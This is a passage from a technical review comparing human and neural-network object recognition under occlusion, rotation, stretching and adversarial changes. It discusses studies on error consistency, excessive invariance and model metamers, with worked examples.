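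Tang and colleagues then examined AlexNet, which processes a picture in one pass. They trained a simple classifier on its features for whole objects and tested it on fragments. It did better than chance but worse than people whenever less than 40% of the object was visible. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, fragments of different categories lay closer to one another than to the whole objects they came from. Hiding most of a chair had moved its feature vector away from those of whole chairs and towards those of other fragments. The farther a picture's vector lay from the centre of its category, the later the brain tended to respond to it, although the correlations were modest, at about 0.3.

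To test whether recurrence could move the vectors back, the researchers connected the 4,096 features of AlexNet's last hidden layer as a Hopfield network. Such a network stores patterns as stable states. Starting from a damaged pattern, it updates repeatedly until it stops changing. In the simplest version, each update multiplies every stored pattern by its overlap with the current state, adds the results, and limits each entry to between −1 and 1.

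Suppose the stored patterns are $(1,1,1,1)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$, and the input is $(1,1,1,0)$, with the last entry hidden. The overlaps are 3 and 1, so the sum is

$$3\,(1,1,1,1) + 1\,(1,1,-1,-1) = (4,4,2,2),$$

which becomes $(1,1,1,1)$ after limiting. The network has filled in the missing entry.

Tang and colleagues' version stored only the features of whole objects and was not trained on fragments. Over successive updates, the fragments' vectors separated and moved towards the right categories. Accuracy rose to 57%, significantly above that of AlexNet alone, and the objects that were hard for the model became more like those that were hard for people. Feeding the model the noise pattern after two updates instead of 256 lowered accuracy from 58% to 37%, much as backward masking does in people.

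These findings make recurrence a plausible explanation of human completion, but they don't show that a classifier needs it. Tang and colleagues point out that adding a layer for each update turns a recurrent network with a fixed number of updates into a one-pass network. Their one-pass models also date from 2016 or earlier. Swin-B, which has no recurrent connections, came close to people on IRUO, even though observers had plenty of time for any extra processing. Recurrence may still be more efficient, because it reuses the same connections and can run more updates on harder pictures.

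However, recurrence can't recover the information needed to tell two objects apart when all of it is hidden. In the small example, the input $(1,1,0,0)$, with both distinguishing entries hidden, overlaps equally with the two stored patterns, and the update returns it unchanged. The visible half fits either object, so a classifier that must still name one has reason to report low confidence.

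## How do people and models compare on rotated and stretched objects?

A rotated or stretched photograph still contains nearly everything the original showed. People can usually name the object in it, though some changes slow them down and others hardly affect them. A comparison with models therefore has to account for how the photograph was changed and how long people could look at it.

### Tilted objects take longer to name

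In 1971, the psychologists Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler showed people pairs of drawings of figures made of cubes and asked whether both drawings showed the same object. The time people took to answer rose roughly in proportion to the angle between the two orientations. The usual explanation is that people turn one figure in their minds until it lines up with the other, a process called mental rotation. Mason and colleagues later adapted the task for vision models.

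In Jolicoeur (1985), *The time to name disoriented natural objects*, students generally took longer to name objects turned further from upright, even though features that are the same at every angle, such as colour, might have been enough to identify them. The study showed 16 students 36 watercolour drawings at six in-plane angles, 60° apart, and timed how quickly they named them. When the drawings were new to them, the students took 129 milliseconds longer to name an upside-down object than an upright one. A straight-line increase with distance from upright accounted for 74% of the variation in naming time between angles.

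Rotating the drawings did not cause more mistakes. Over the whole experiment, the error rate was 5.0% for upright drawings and 4.7% for upside-down ones, so accuracy alone would have shown no effect of rotation.

The delay was longer when the drawings had no colour. People took 280 milliseconds longer to name a black-and-white outline for the first time when it was rotated 120° than when it was upright, compared with 102 milliseconds for the watercolours, although the two sets also showed different objects. People named upside-down outlines faster than the trend predicted, possibly because some objects, such as a television set, look much the same upside down.

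Practice reduced the delay only for the pictures people had practised on. In a third experiment, 36 students named one set of objects five times and then a new set once. Tilt slowed them as much on the new set as it had at the start of the first, so they had become familiar with the first set of drawings rather than better at reading tilted pictures in general.

Jolicoeur also asked people whether a tilted object would face left or right if it were upright, a task that psychologists usually explain by mental rotation. Up to 120°, tilt slowed this decision as much as it slowed naming, which suggested that people also name new pictures by mental rotation. In a later study, *The influence of perceived rotary motion on the recognition of rotated objects*, Jolicoeur, Corballis and Lawson made the object appear to turn while people responded. The apparent motion sped up or slowed down the left-or-right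 decision, depending on its direction, but did not affect naming times. This suggests that people do not name objects by mental rotation, and that tilt slows the two tasks for different reasons.

Tilt reduces accuracy when people see an object only briefly. *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* (1998) reports that people recognized tilted objects less efficiently when a masking pattern quickly replaced the picture. The effect was larger when the wrong answers looked similar to the object, so multiple-choice scores depend partly on which wrong answers are offered.

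Rotation in depth adds a further difficulty, because an object that points towards the viewer looks shortened and hides some of its parts. Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur, in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, found that tilting a picture and foreshortening the object each made the object harder to identify. The two effects did not interact, so tilting added about the same delay whether or not the object was foreshortened.

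### Stretched faces

People tolerate stretching well, at least in faces. Hole, George and colleagues (2002) stretched photographs of faces to twice their height without changing the width, and people recognised them as quickly and accurately as unstretched ones. Sandford and Burton count this among the evidence against the popular theory that people identify a face by the exact distances between its features.

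The geometry explains why the result is a problem for that theory. Doubling the height doubles the distance from the eyes to the mouth but leaves the distance between the eyes unchanged, so the ratio of the two doubles. A line that sloped at 45° now slopes at about 63°. Ratios between two vertical distances, or between two horizontal ones, stay the same. People must therefore either rely on features that stretching preserves or correct for the stretch before comparing the face with memory.

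The tolerance extends to much stronger distortions. Discover's *We're Good At Recognizing Distorted Faces* reports that Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues squeezed pictures of celebrities horizontally or vertically. Removing up to 80% of the width or height had almost no effect on recognition accuracy, which began to decline beyond that point. Celebrities are familiar from many photographs, so people may tolerate less stretching in a stranger's face or an unfamiliar object.

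Turning a face upside down preserves every distance and ratio, yet Jolicoeur cites earlier work showing that upside-down faces are particularly hard to recognise. So how well people tolerate a transformation doesn't depend only on how much of the geometry it preserves. A model that matched people would recognise a strongly stretched familiar face more easily than an upside-down one.

### Turning and resizing objects separately

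In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on computer-generated pictures of 17 objects, including a jeep, a park bench and a hammerhead shark. They rotated each object about one axis at a time and placed it on a grey background or one of two suitable photographs. The networks had to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Compared with pictures of objects within 10° of upright, accuracy fell by 29.5% on average, with drops ranging from 14.5% to 45.5% depending on the network.

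Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, a large convolutional network trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop. More training data generally helped if the network was also large enough, while the choice between convolutional networks and transformers made little difference. But SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion images, did worse than Noisy Student. Noisy Student's training had included rotated and sheared images, while SWAG's had included only crops and mirror images.

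Most networks found in-plane rotation only slightly easier than rotation in depth. All of them did worst on rotation in depth at 90°, which is consistent with the geometry, since a quarter-turn can point a long object straight at the viewer. Noisy Student, whose training included rotated pictures, did very well when the whole picture turned, but less well when an object turned in depth or turned against an upright background.

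Most of the weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright behind a tilted object, presumably because they recognised parts of the scene, while the best networks did better when the background turned with the object. Abbas and Deny suggest that the mismatch between a tilted object and an upright scene made the best networks perform worse. Consistent with this, those networks improved when a plain grey background replaced the scene.

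Resizing the object while it stayed upright severely reduced the accuracy of most networks but hardly affected the best ones. Combining resizing with rotation about all three axes reduced accuracy by between 24.5% and 78.2%. Multiplying a network's accuracy under rotation alone by its accuracy under resizing alone predicted most of these results. For example, a network that is right on 80% of the rotated pictures and 90% of the resized ones should be right on 72% of the pictures with both changes. The product is the accuracy one would expect if the two changes caused errors independently.

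Unlike Abbas and Deny, Engstrom and colleagues varied position, and they found that shifting a picture reduced worst-case accuracy less than rotating it did. Engstrom and colleagues used older networks and ordinary photographs, so the sizes of the effects can't be compared across the two studies. The resizing was uniform, so it doesn't show whether networks tolerate stretched objects as well as people tolerate stretched faces.

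These computer-generated poses are probably harsher than everyday views. The networks' accuracy was on average only 5.2% lower on about 10,000 frames from videos filmed by people walking around real objects than on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Someone who walks around a bench films its back and sides but rarely its underside.

Abbas and Deny judged for themselves which of the best network's mistakes a person would make, without testing people. They expected people to misidentify a hammerhead shark when its head was out of view, but not to mistake a tank for a shield or a bicycle for a unicycle. Their judgment is plausible, but they already knew what each object was when they made it.

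### People and models on the same pictures

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, provided the missing human scores. They took 3D models of 51 kinds of object, all of which the same Noisy Student network (here called EfficientNet) recognised when upright. They rendered each object in 180 random orientations and selected up to three pictures of it: one upright, one in an unusual pose that EfficientNet recognised, and one in an unusual pose that it got wrong. EfficientNet recognised six of the objects in all 180 orientations, so these had no picture of the last kind, leaving 147 pictures in total. None had a background, so there were no clues from the surroundings.

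Everyone chose between the correct name and a wrong one for each picture. The wrong name was EfficientNet's answer if it had misclassified the picture, and usually its second choice if it hadn't. Guessing would score 50%.

Half of the 24 observers first saw each picture for 40 milliseconds, and the other half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering checkerboard then replaced the picture for half a second, and the two names appeared. No observer saw the same object in more than one pose. Afterwards, the observers answered the same questions with no time limit while the picture and both names stayed on the screen, and took 2 seconds on average.

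| | Upright | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4-vision-preview | 100% | 79.7% |
| SWAG, the best pure vision network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of five pure vision networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
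| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With enough time, people named objects in unusual poses as reliably as upright ones. The five pure vision networks, which only classify images, lost about a third of their accuracy. They were nearly perfect on the upright pictures, so the artificial look of the objects can't explain the drop. They also scored between 91% and 100% on objects turned by only 10°.

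A two-choice test makes weak performance look better than it is. If an observer recognises a share $k$ of the pictures and guesses on the rest, the expected accuracy is $k + (1-k)/2$. Under this simple model, SWAG's 70.1% accuracy corresponds to recognising about 40% of the unusual poses, about the same as people who saw them for 40 milliseconds. People with unlimited time recognised about 98%.

The two Gemini models came close to people, while the other vision-language models ranged from 85% to below chance. An answer outside the two options counted as wrong, which may have contributed to the lowest score. Unlike the pure vision networks, people and most of these models could reconsider a picture with the two names in mind. This can't fully explain Gemini's success, because GPT-4o and both Claude models could do it too. All the models in the table date from 2024 or earlier, and they differ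 so much from one another that their scores are a poor guide to those of newer systems.

The choice of pictures puts the networks at a disadvantage, because EfficientNet had failed on 45 of the 96 unusual poses and networks tend to share such failures. The five pure vision networks averaged 54.2% on those 45 poses and 80.0% on the ones EfficientNet recognised, while people showed no significant difference between the two groups. Ollikka and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only the poses EfficientNet had recognised. People still did better, scoring nearly 100% compared with 82% for the best pure vision network.

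A rough correction gives a similar result. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%, but pictures it fails on make up 47% of the test. Reweighting the pictures it gets right and wrong to match the 14.5% rate raises the five networks' average accuracy from 67% to about 76%.

Neither figure accounts for how the wrong names were chosen. The wrong name was always one that EfficientNet was prone to choose, and other networks may well have been more prone to choose it than people were. *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* supports this concern, since rotation did more harm when the alternatives resembled the object. Wrong names drawn from people's mistakes would probably have narrowed the gap, though it's hard to say by how much.

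### What the extra time is for

When the time limit was removed, observers had already seen each picture once and could read the names while looking at it, so viewing time was not the only change. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds isolates viewing time better because the procedure was otherwise the same. The longer viewing time raised accuracy on unusual poses from 70% to 88%, but only from 90% to 98% on upright objects.

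Ollikka and colleagues consider several explanations. People may need longer to collect enough visual detail from a difficult picture. They may also need recurrent processing, which the checkerboard would interrupt, as masking seems to do for partly hidden objects. Or other brain regions may help, for example by directing the eyes to one part of the object after another. That help probably begins only after about 150 milliseconds, too late to explain the improvement before then.

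Viewing time also matters when interpreting earlier reports that networks had caught up with people. Ollikka and colleagues point to a large 2021 comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, which found that networks were closing the gap on many kinds of distorted image. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and might have done better with more time. Most of the distortions, such as blur, changed local texture but not the object's shape or pose.

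### Equal accuracy and equal mistakes

After 40 milliseconds, people were about as accurate on unusual poses as the pure vision networks. They could have failed on the same pictures as the networks or on entirely different ones.

Simply counting how often two observers agree is misleading, because accurate observers agree a good deal by chance. If one is right with probability $p_i$ and the other with probability $p_j$, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

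$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

of the trials. Error consistency compares this with the agreement actually observed, $c_{\text{obs}}$:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

A value of 1 means identical failures and 0 means chance agreement, as on the scale Li and colleagues used for covered pictures. A negative value means two observers agree less often than chance predicts.

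Suppose two observers are each 90% accurate. Chance agreement is $0.81 + 0.01 = 82\%$. If they agree on 91% of trials, then $\kappa = 0.09/0.18 = 0.5$. On 200 pictures, each observer would make 20 mistakes and they would share 11 of them, while unrelated mistakes would overlap on about 2 pictures. If no mistakes overlapped, the observers would still agree 80% of the time, but $\kappa$ would be −0.11.

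Error consistency ($\kappa$) can't reach 1 when two observers differ in accuracy, because the less accurate one must make some mistakes that the other doesn't. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on unusual poses, and the average network scored 67.1%. Even if every human mistake were on a picture the network also got wrong, $\kappa$ would be only about 0.04. Ollikka and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the networks with people who saw the pictures for 40 milliseconds.

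At that matched accuracy, the networks' mistakes were significantly more consistent with one another than with people's. Part of the networks' agreement comes from the choice of pictures. If two networks each scored 80% on one group of poses and 54% on the other, and their mistakes were otherwise unrelated, $\kappa$ would still be about 0.08. The significance test also treated every pair of observers as independent, although each network appeared in several pairs. The result's direction is credible, but the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.0004 implies.

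Individual mistakes suggest why the patterns differ. The networks labelled a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while people usually recognised it from its overall shape. People often failed to recognise a jellyfish, which resembles a lampshade in outline and colour. The networks identified it correctly, possibly from the markings on its body. Ollikka and colleagues infer that people with little time rely on overall structure and networks rely on detail. They acknowledge that a proper test would require changing an object's surface texture independently of its shape.

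### Which class gets mistaken for which

With more than two classes to choose from, two observers can both misclassify a picture and still give different answers. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines these wrong answers using about 83,000 existing human responses to photographs in 16 classes. The photographs had undergone 12 kinds of distortion, including rotation, loss of contrast and added noise. The main results combine all 12, so they describe how people and networks fail on distorted pictures in general and don't isolate rotation.

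The analysis starts from a confusion matrix, in which $C_{ij}$ is the share of pictures of class $i$ that an observer assigns to class $j$. Confusion is often asymmetric. For example, if someone calls 6% of the bears dogs but only 2% of the dogs bears, the two directions differ by 0.04. Caglar and colleagues counted how many of the 120 pairs of the sixteen classes had any such difference, and measured the average difference in those pairs.

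| | Share of pairs with a lopsided confusion | Average difference in those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one kind of distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on mixed noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

People had many slightly lopsided confusions, while the networks had fewer but much more lopsided ones. Three standard convolutional networks were about as accurate as people, but their confusions were still significantly more lopsided overall. The wrong answer a network gave most often also changed with the distortion. ResNet-152 often answered "dog" or "keyboard" under noise, but "bottle", "chair" or "clock" when a filter had removed the coarse structure of the picture.

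The result for the strength of confusions is more reliable than the one for their number, because a pair counts as lopsided however small the difference, so more responses produce more lopsided pairs. When Caglar and colleagues cut the pooled human data down to as many responses as one person gave, the share of lopsided pairs fell to 0.33. The average difference was still smaller for each individual person (0.024 to 0.043) than for the standard networks and a group of networks trained from scratch on distorted pictures (at least 0.121).

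Specialised training on distorted pictures removed the networks' strong confusions but did not make them fail as people do. Networks trained on a single distortion or on mixed noise were more accurate than people, and their confusions were fewer and weaker. They were indistinguishable from people on a single score for overall asymmetry, so that score alone would have been misleading.

High error consistency doesn't guarantee human-like confusions either, because a network can fail on many of the same pictures as people but choose different wrong classes. Caglar and colleagues also examined 15 newer networks, including CLIP and SWAG. Those with the most human-like error consistency had lopsided confusions in only about half of the pairs, compared with 92% for people in the same analysis.

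### How gradually performance declines

The same researchers also compare how people and networks lose information as pictures get worse. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how much information a system needs in order to keep its errors below a given cost. If $\rho(x,y)$ is the cost of answering $y$ when the true class is $x$, the least information required for an average cost of at most $D$ is

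$$R(D) = \min_{q(y\mid x)} I(X;Y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\rho(X,Y)] \le D,$$

where $q(y\mid x)$ is the probability of each answer and $I(X;Y)$ is the information, in bits, that the answer carries about the true class. With 16 equally common classes, identifying every picture correctly takes $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits, and answering without looking takes none.

Nobody knows the true penalty for each mistake, so Caglar and colleagues infer it from the confusions, giving a high penalty to mistakes that an observer rarely makes. They then trace the curve $R(D)$ and measure its slope and what they call its curvature, which is how much the slope varies. Low curvature means that errors increase gradually as information is lost, while high curvature suggests that accuracy collapses past some threshold.

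Most of the 18 networks had steeper and more curved trade-offs than people, even after adjusting for accuracy. CLIP was about as accurate as people, but its curve was steeper and less even. A network can resemble people in how gradually it fails and still make different mistakes. Vision transformers were the only family whose curvature did not differ significantly from people's, but their confusions were among the least human-like.

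The size of these differences is hard to interpret because curvature depends strongly on how much of the curve one traces. Networks that see only small patches of the picture had about 29 times the human curvature, but in the work on directional confusions, tracing a different range changed the curvature by up to four orders of magnitude. The ranking of observers stayed fairly stable, so it is better evidence than the ratios between them.

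Networks trained from scratch on distorted pictures came closer to the human curve but were less accurate than people. Training on one distortion or on mixed noise made networks more accurate than people, and their curvature fell below the human level. None of the networks combined a gradual decline with high overall efficiency the way people did.

The two papers by Caglar and colleagues disagree about how much of the relationship between concentrated confusions and the shape of the curve is explained by accuracy. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* reports that concentrated confusions predict the curve's shape beyond what accuracy explains. In the paper on directional confusions, accuracy accounts for most of the relationship in the data from people and networks. That paper's clearest evidence for a separate effect comes from simulated observers, whose confusions the researchers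 could vary while controlling for accuracy.

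## Can a classifier ignore too much?

Even an ideal classifier should sometimes change its answer when an image is transformed, although many failures under rotation and occlusion are changes that people would not have made. For example, if a 9 is exactly a 6 turned by 180°, a classifier that is invariant to all rotations must give both digits the same label, so it can't tell a 6 from a 9 in a house number.

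### The 6 and the 9

Suppose a test set consists of pictures of 6s, each paired with an upside-down copy that counts as a 9. A rotation-invariant classifier gives both pictures in a pair the same label, so it gets at most half of the set right. A larger network or more training can't raise that limit. Answering at random doesn't help either, because a classifier that answers "6" with probability $p$ and "9" otherwise, on both pictures, gets $p + (1-p) = 1$ of the two right on average.

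The same reasoning works for any group of transformations. An invariant classifier gives one answer per orbit, and the best it can do is choose the most common label there:

$$\text{accuracy} \le \mathbb{E}_{\text{orbit}}\Big[\max_y P(y \mid \text{orbit})\Big].$$

If all ten digits are equally common and only the 6s and 9s share orbits, accuracy cannot exceed 90%. A classifier can therefore have a respectable overall score and still be completely unable to tell two classes apart.

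Handwritten 6s and 9s are often not exact rotations of each other. Many people write a 9 with a straight stem and a 6 with a curved one, and even a rotation-invariant classifier can use that difference to help tell them apart. An equivariant encoder avoids the problem if the picture's upright direction is known, because its features preserve the angle. If nobody knows which way up the digit was, people can't tell a 6 from a 9 either, which is why pool balls have a line under both numbers.

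### How far can a picture change before its label does?

The label-preserving range is the extent of a transformation over which people still give the image the same label. Let $\mathcal{O}(x)$ be the label that people give to picture $x$, and let $g_t$ be a transformation of strength $t$, such as a rotation by $t$ degrees. The range is then

$$T(x) = \{\,t : \mathcal{O}(g_t x) = \mathcal{O}(x)\,\}.$$

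Which changes a classifier should ignore depends on the image, the class and the task. A grey square in the lower left corner may hide some grass in one photograph of a cat and the whole cat in another. A half-turn leaves a 0 or an 8 unchanged but makes a 6 look like a 9. A classifier that recognises dogs should ignore rotation, but one that determines which way up a photograph is has to detect it. Celebrities' faces remained recognisable after losing most of their width, whereas a square stretched to be 20% wider is no longer a square.

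The range of rotations that a classifier should ignore can also have gaps. The letter N turns into a Z at 90° and back into an N at 180°. At some angles in between, people hesitate or disagree about which letter they see, which is a reason for a classifier to lower its confidence there.

When a picture $x$ becomes $x^*$, a classifier is too sensitive if its answer changes although people's label stays the same, and too invariant if its answer stays the same although people would now choose another class. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-case accuracy measures only excessive sensitivity, because they limited rotations to 30°, where digits usually keep their labels. With a limit of 180°, their test would have marked a network wrong for correctly reading an upside-down 6 as a 9.

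### Different pictures, identical scores

One could exempt the 6 and the 9 by hand. But ordinary training also produces invariances that nobody intended, as Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated with a network that loses no information. It turns a picture of $d$ numbers into exactly $d$ outputs and can also run backwards, from outputs to picture. For ImageNet, 1,000 of the outputs are the class scores, $z_s$, and the classifier ignores the others, $z_n$. The researchers took the scores from one photograph, A, and the ignored outputs from another, B, and ran the network backwards:

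$$x^* = F^{-1}(z_s^A,\ z_n^B).$$

The resulting picture looked like B, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as A for all 1,000 classes. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%, so it wasn't an unusually poor classifier. A gradient search produced similar pictures for ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards, although the scores matched only approximately.

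Some different pictures must have identical scores, because fixing 1,000 scores leaves about 149,500 of a photograph's 150,528 numbers free to vary. More informatively, the scores can stay the same even under changes that people consider decisive, such as swapping one object for another.

Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every feature that would help. To test this, they added a single pixel to each handwritten training digit, whose position gave away the class. A ResNet trained on these images learned to ignore the digits themselves. It made no mistakes on the training images, but without the extra pixel it got 73.8% of the test digits wrong. When background textures gave away the class during training and were then shuffled, its error rate was 87.8%.

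The proposed remedy adds a second classifier trained to predict the label from the ignored outputs, while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. This moves label information into the scores. In the invertible network, it lowered the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% in the pixel test and from 73.7% to 60.0% in the texture test. These are large improvements, but the remaining errors show that the classifier still depends heavily on the missing clue.

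The same mechanism could affect how a classifier responds to occlusion. A network that has learned to recognise boats by the water may keep answering "boat" when something covers the boat completely, even though people no longer give that answer.

### Robust to the wrong changes

Jacobsen and colleagues let their pictures differ from the originals by any amount. Without a limit, the second error is trivial to produce, since an ordinary 3 that a network misclassifies as an 8 counts as an 8 that was altered into a 3 without changing the network's answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore limited the size of the changes. It used MNIST, the only image dataset on which networks of the time could resist sizeable pixel changes.

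For each digit, their program rotated and shifted training digits of other classes slightly to line them up with the original, and picked the nearest. It then made the original more like that neighbour. One version kept the number of altered pixels small by dropping clusters of changes that weren't needed. Another limited the change in each pixel's brightness to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor.

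Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Limit on the change | Label changed, automatic method | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (median of 25 out of 784 in successful cases) | 55% | – |
| Brightness, up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| Brightness, up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

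Everyone agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits, so careless labelling can't explain these results. Tramèr and colleagues next checked how often networks gave the same new labels to the digits that people now read differently.

| Agreement with people | Few pixels | Up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarial training, brightness changes up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
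| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |
| Binary-ABS, another defence | 47% | 0% | 8% |

The percentages are based on small numbers of digit images, and some of the changes go beyond what a particular defence was meant to withstand. Still, every defended network did worse than the standard one in every column. In another series of networks, training against larger brightness changes lowered agreement with people, and even training against changes below 0.1 lowered it somewhat. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that networks trained to resist small pixel changes were more prone to this error than undefended ones.

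One network came with a certificate, a proof that its predictions don't change within a stated range. The certificate guaranteed correct answers on 87% of the test digits under any brightness change up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that limit, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the hand-altered digits, they matched people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original label even for altered digits that people now read as something else.

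The underlying argument doesn't depend on MNIST. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that makes people choose another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\,\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta) \notin \{\mathcal{O}(x), \bot\}\,\},$$

where $\bot$ stands for pictures that people can't label at all. Pixel distance matches human judgment poorly, so there are usually pictures farther away than $\varepsilon^*(x)$ that keep the original label. If a network's answer is stable only up to $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it may get those more distant pictures wrong. If its answer is stable beyond $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it is certain to get the nearest picture of another class wrong. No single radius avoids both errors.

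A better distance would solve the problem, but finding a perfect one is as hard as the classification task itself. Under a perfect distance, every picture with the same label as $x$ would be closer to $x$ than any picture with a different label, so one labelled example per class would be enough to classify every other picture by its nearest neighbour.

Rotation angle has the same problem as pixel distance. If a classifier is stable only up to 45°, it may misread an upside-down N, although people wouldn't. If it is stable up to 180°, it has to read an N turned by 90° as an N, where people see a Z. The permitted angles have to vary with the class, and sometimes they form separate ranges, such as those around 0° and 180° for N.

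For photographs, the evidence consists of examples. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, which changed the photograph by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Any dataset with small objects has this problem, because a small change in pixel distance is enough to cover the object. The networks of 2020 weren't robust to changes of that size in photographs, so the researchers couldn't measure how much harm such robustness would do.

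It may seem odd that overly invariant networks score so well on ordinary test digits. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and clean, so ambiguous shapes between two classes rarely appear. Crude features can also predict the class in such a tidy collection. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one after brightness changes of 0.4. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made networks agree with people more often, although those trained against large brightness changes still did worse than an undefended one. (Resisting pixel changes and resisting rotations can also compete with each other during training.)

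### Which pictures does a network treat as the same?

A rotation test starts from a change the researcher chose, so it can miss invariances that nobody thought to look for. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from the network's activations instead. They searched for model metamers, which are pictures that produce nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen layer. The name comes from colour vision research, where metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look identical.

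The search starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring the activations closer to those of the photograph. A metamer's feature vector at the chosen layer is almost identical to the photograph's, however much the pixels differ. Each later layer computes its output from the one before, so it can't recover the difference, and the network gives both pictures the same label. Feather and colleagues accepted a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of two random training pictures match each other, and the network gave it the photograph's label.

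People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. If a network ignores only what people ignore when they name objects, people should recognise its metamers. This is a fairer test than asking whether a metamer looks like the original image, because a network trained to name objects doesn't need to preserve every visible detail.

For ten networks trained to recognise objects, people recognised fewer of the pictures the deeper the layer. At the deepest layers they were close to chance (about 6% for 16 categories), and many of the pictures looked like noise. The networks recognised these pictures as reliably as the original photographs. Results were similar for self-supervised networks and for networks trained on pictures with altered textures to make them rely more on shape.

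Adversarial training made the metamers much easier for people to recognise, whereas training with random changes of the same size didn't. Even after adversarial training, people still couldn't recognise some of the late-layer metamers. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, resistance to pixel attacks wasn't significantly correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (a correlation of 0.31). In another comparison, two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally resistant, but people recognised the metamers of the one with less aliasing more often. The filtering that reduces aliasing and steadies features under small shifts may therefore also remove some unwanted invariances.

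Passing the metamer test would show only that a network doesn't ignore too much, not that its invariances match those of humans. A network that responded differently to every pixel change would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

### Moving as far away as possible

Matching an entire layer is a strict condition that tends to keep a picture close to the original. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for the outer limits of what a network tolerates, using a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze (SnS). "Stretching" here means pushing a representation away from its starting point, not changing a picture's aspect ratio.

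The researchers choose a target unit $u$, such as the output for "cup", and a reference picture. The program then looks for pictures that pursue two goals at once:

$$\text{maximise } \|a^{\kappa} - a^{\kappa}_{\text{ref}}\| \quad\text{and}\quad \text{minimise } |a_u - a_{u,\text{ref}}|.$$

Here $a^{\kappa}$ is the representation at layer $\kappa$ and $a_u$ is the response of the target unit. The search changes the 4,096 numbers that control an image generator, keeps the best candidates from each batch of 50 and varies them again. It doesn't need gradients, so in principle it could also work with recordings from a living brain.

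Tausani and colleagues applied SnS to a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one. Pushing the pixels away from the reference mainly changed brightness and contrast. Pushing a middle layer away changed texture and colour, and pushing a late layer away changed the object's pose or produced several copies of it. In the adversarially trained network, the pictures made by pushing the pixels were farther from the reference than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies, but they reduced the target unit's response less than the most extreme of those copies did. The comparison uses pixel distance, which favours brightness changes because they can greatly increase that distance without changing the picture's content.

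Twenty-five people then saw pictures from 12 classes for 50 milliseconds each. They recognised the pictures made for the adversarially trained network more often than those made for the standard one. The adversarially trained network's pictures became harder to recognise as the stretched layer got deeper, whereas the standard network's pictures were easiest to recognise when they came from late layers. Adversarial training had therefore made the network more like people mainly in its tolerance of simple changes.

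The researchers also compared SnS with metamers, using other networks as observers. The table gives the accuracy of six adversarially trained observers, where chance is 8%. The successes and failures of these six matched people's more closely than those of standard networks did.

| Pictures made for | Pixels | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50, metamers | 98.9% | 88.3% | 12.1% |
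| Standard ResNet-50, SnS | 22.4% | 25.6% | 63.6% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, metamers | 98.9% | 98.5% | 99.0% |
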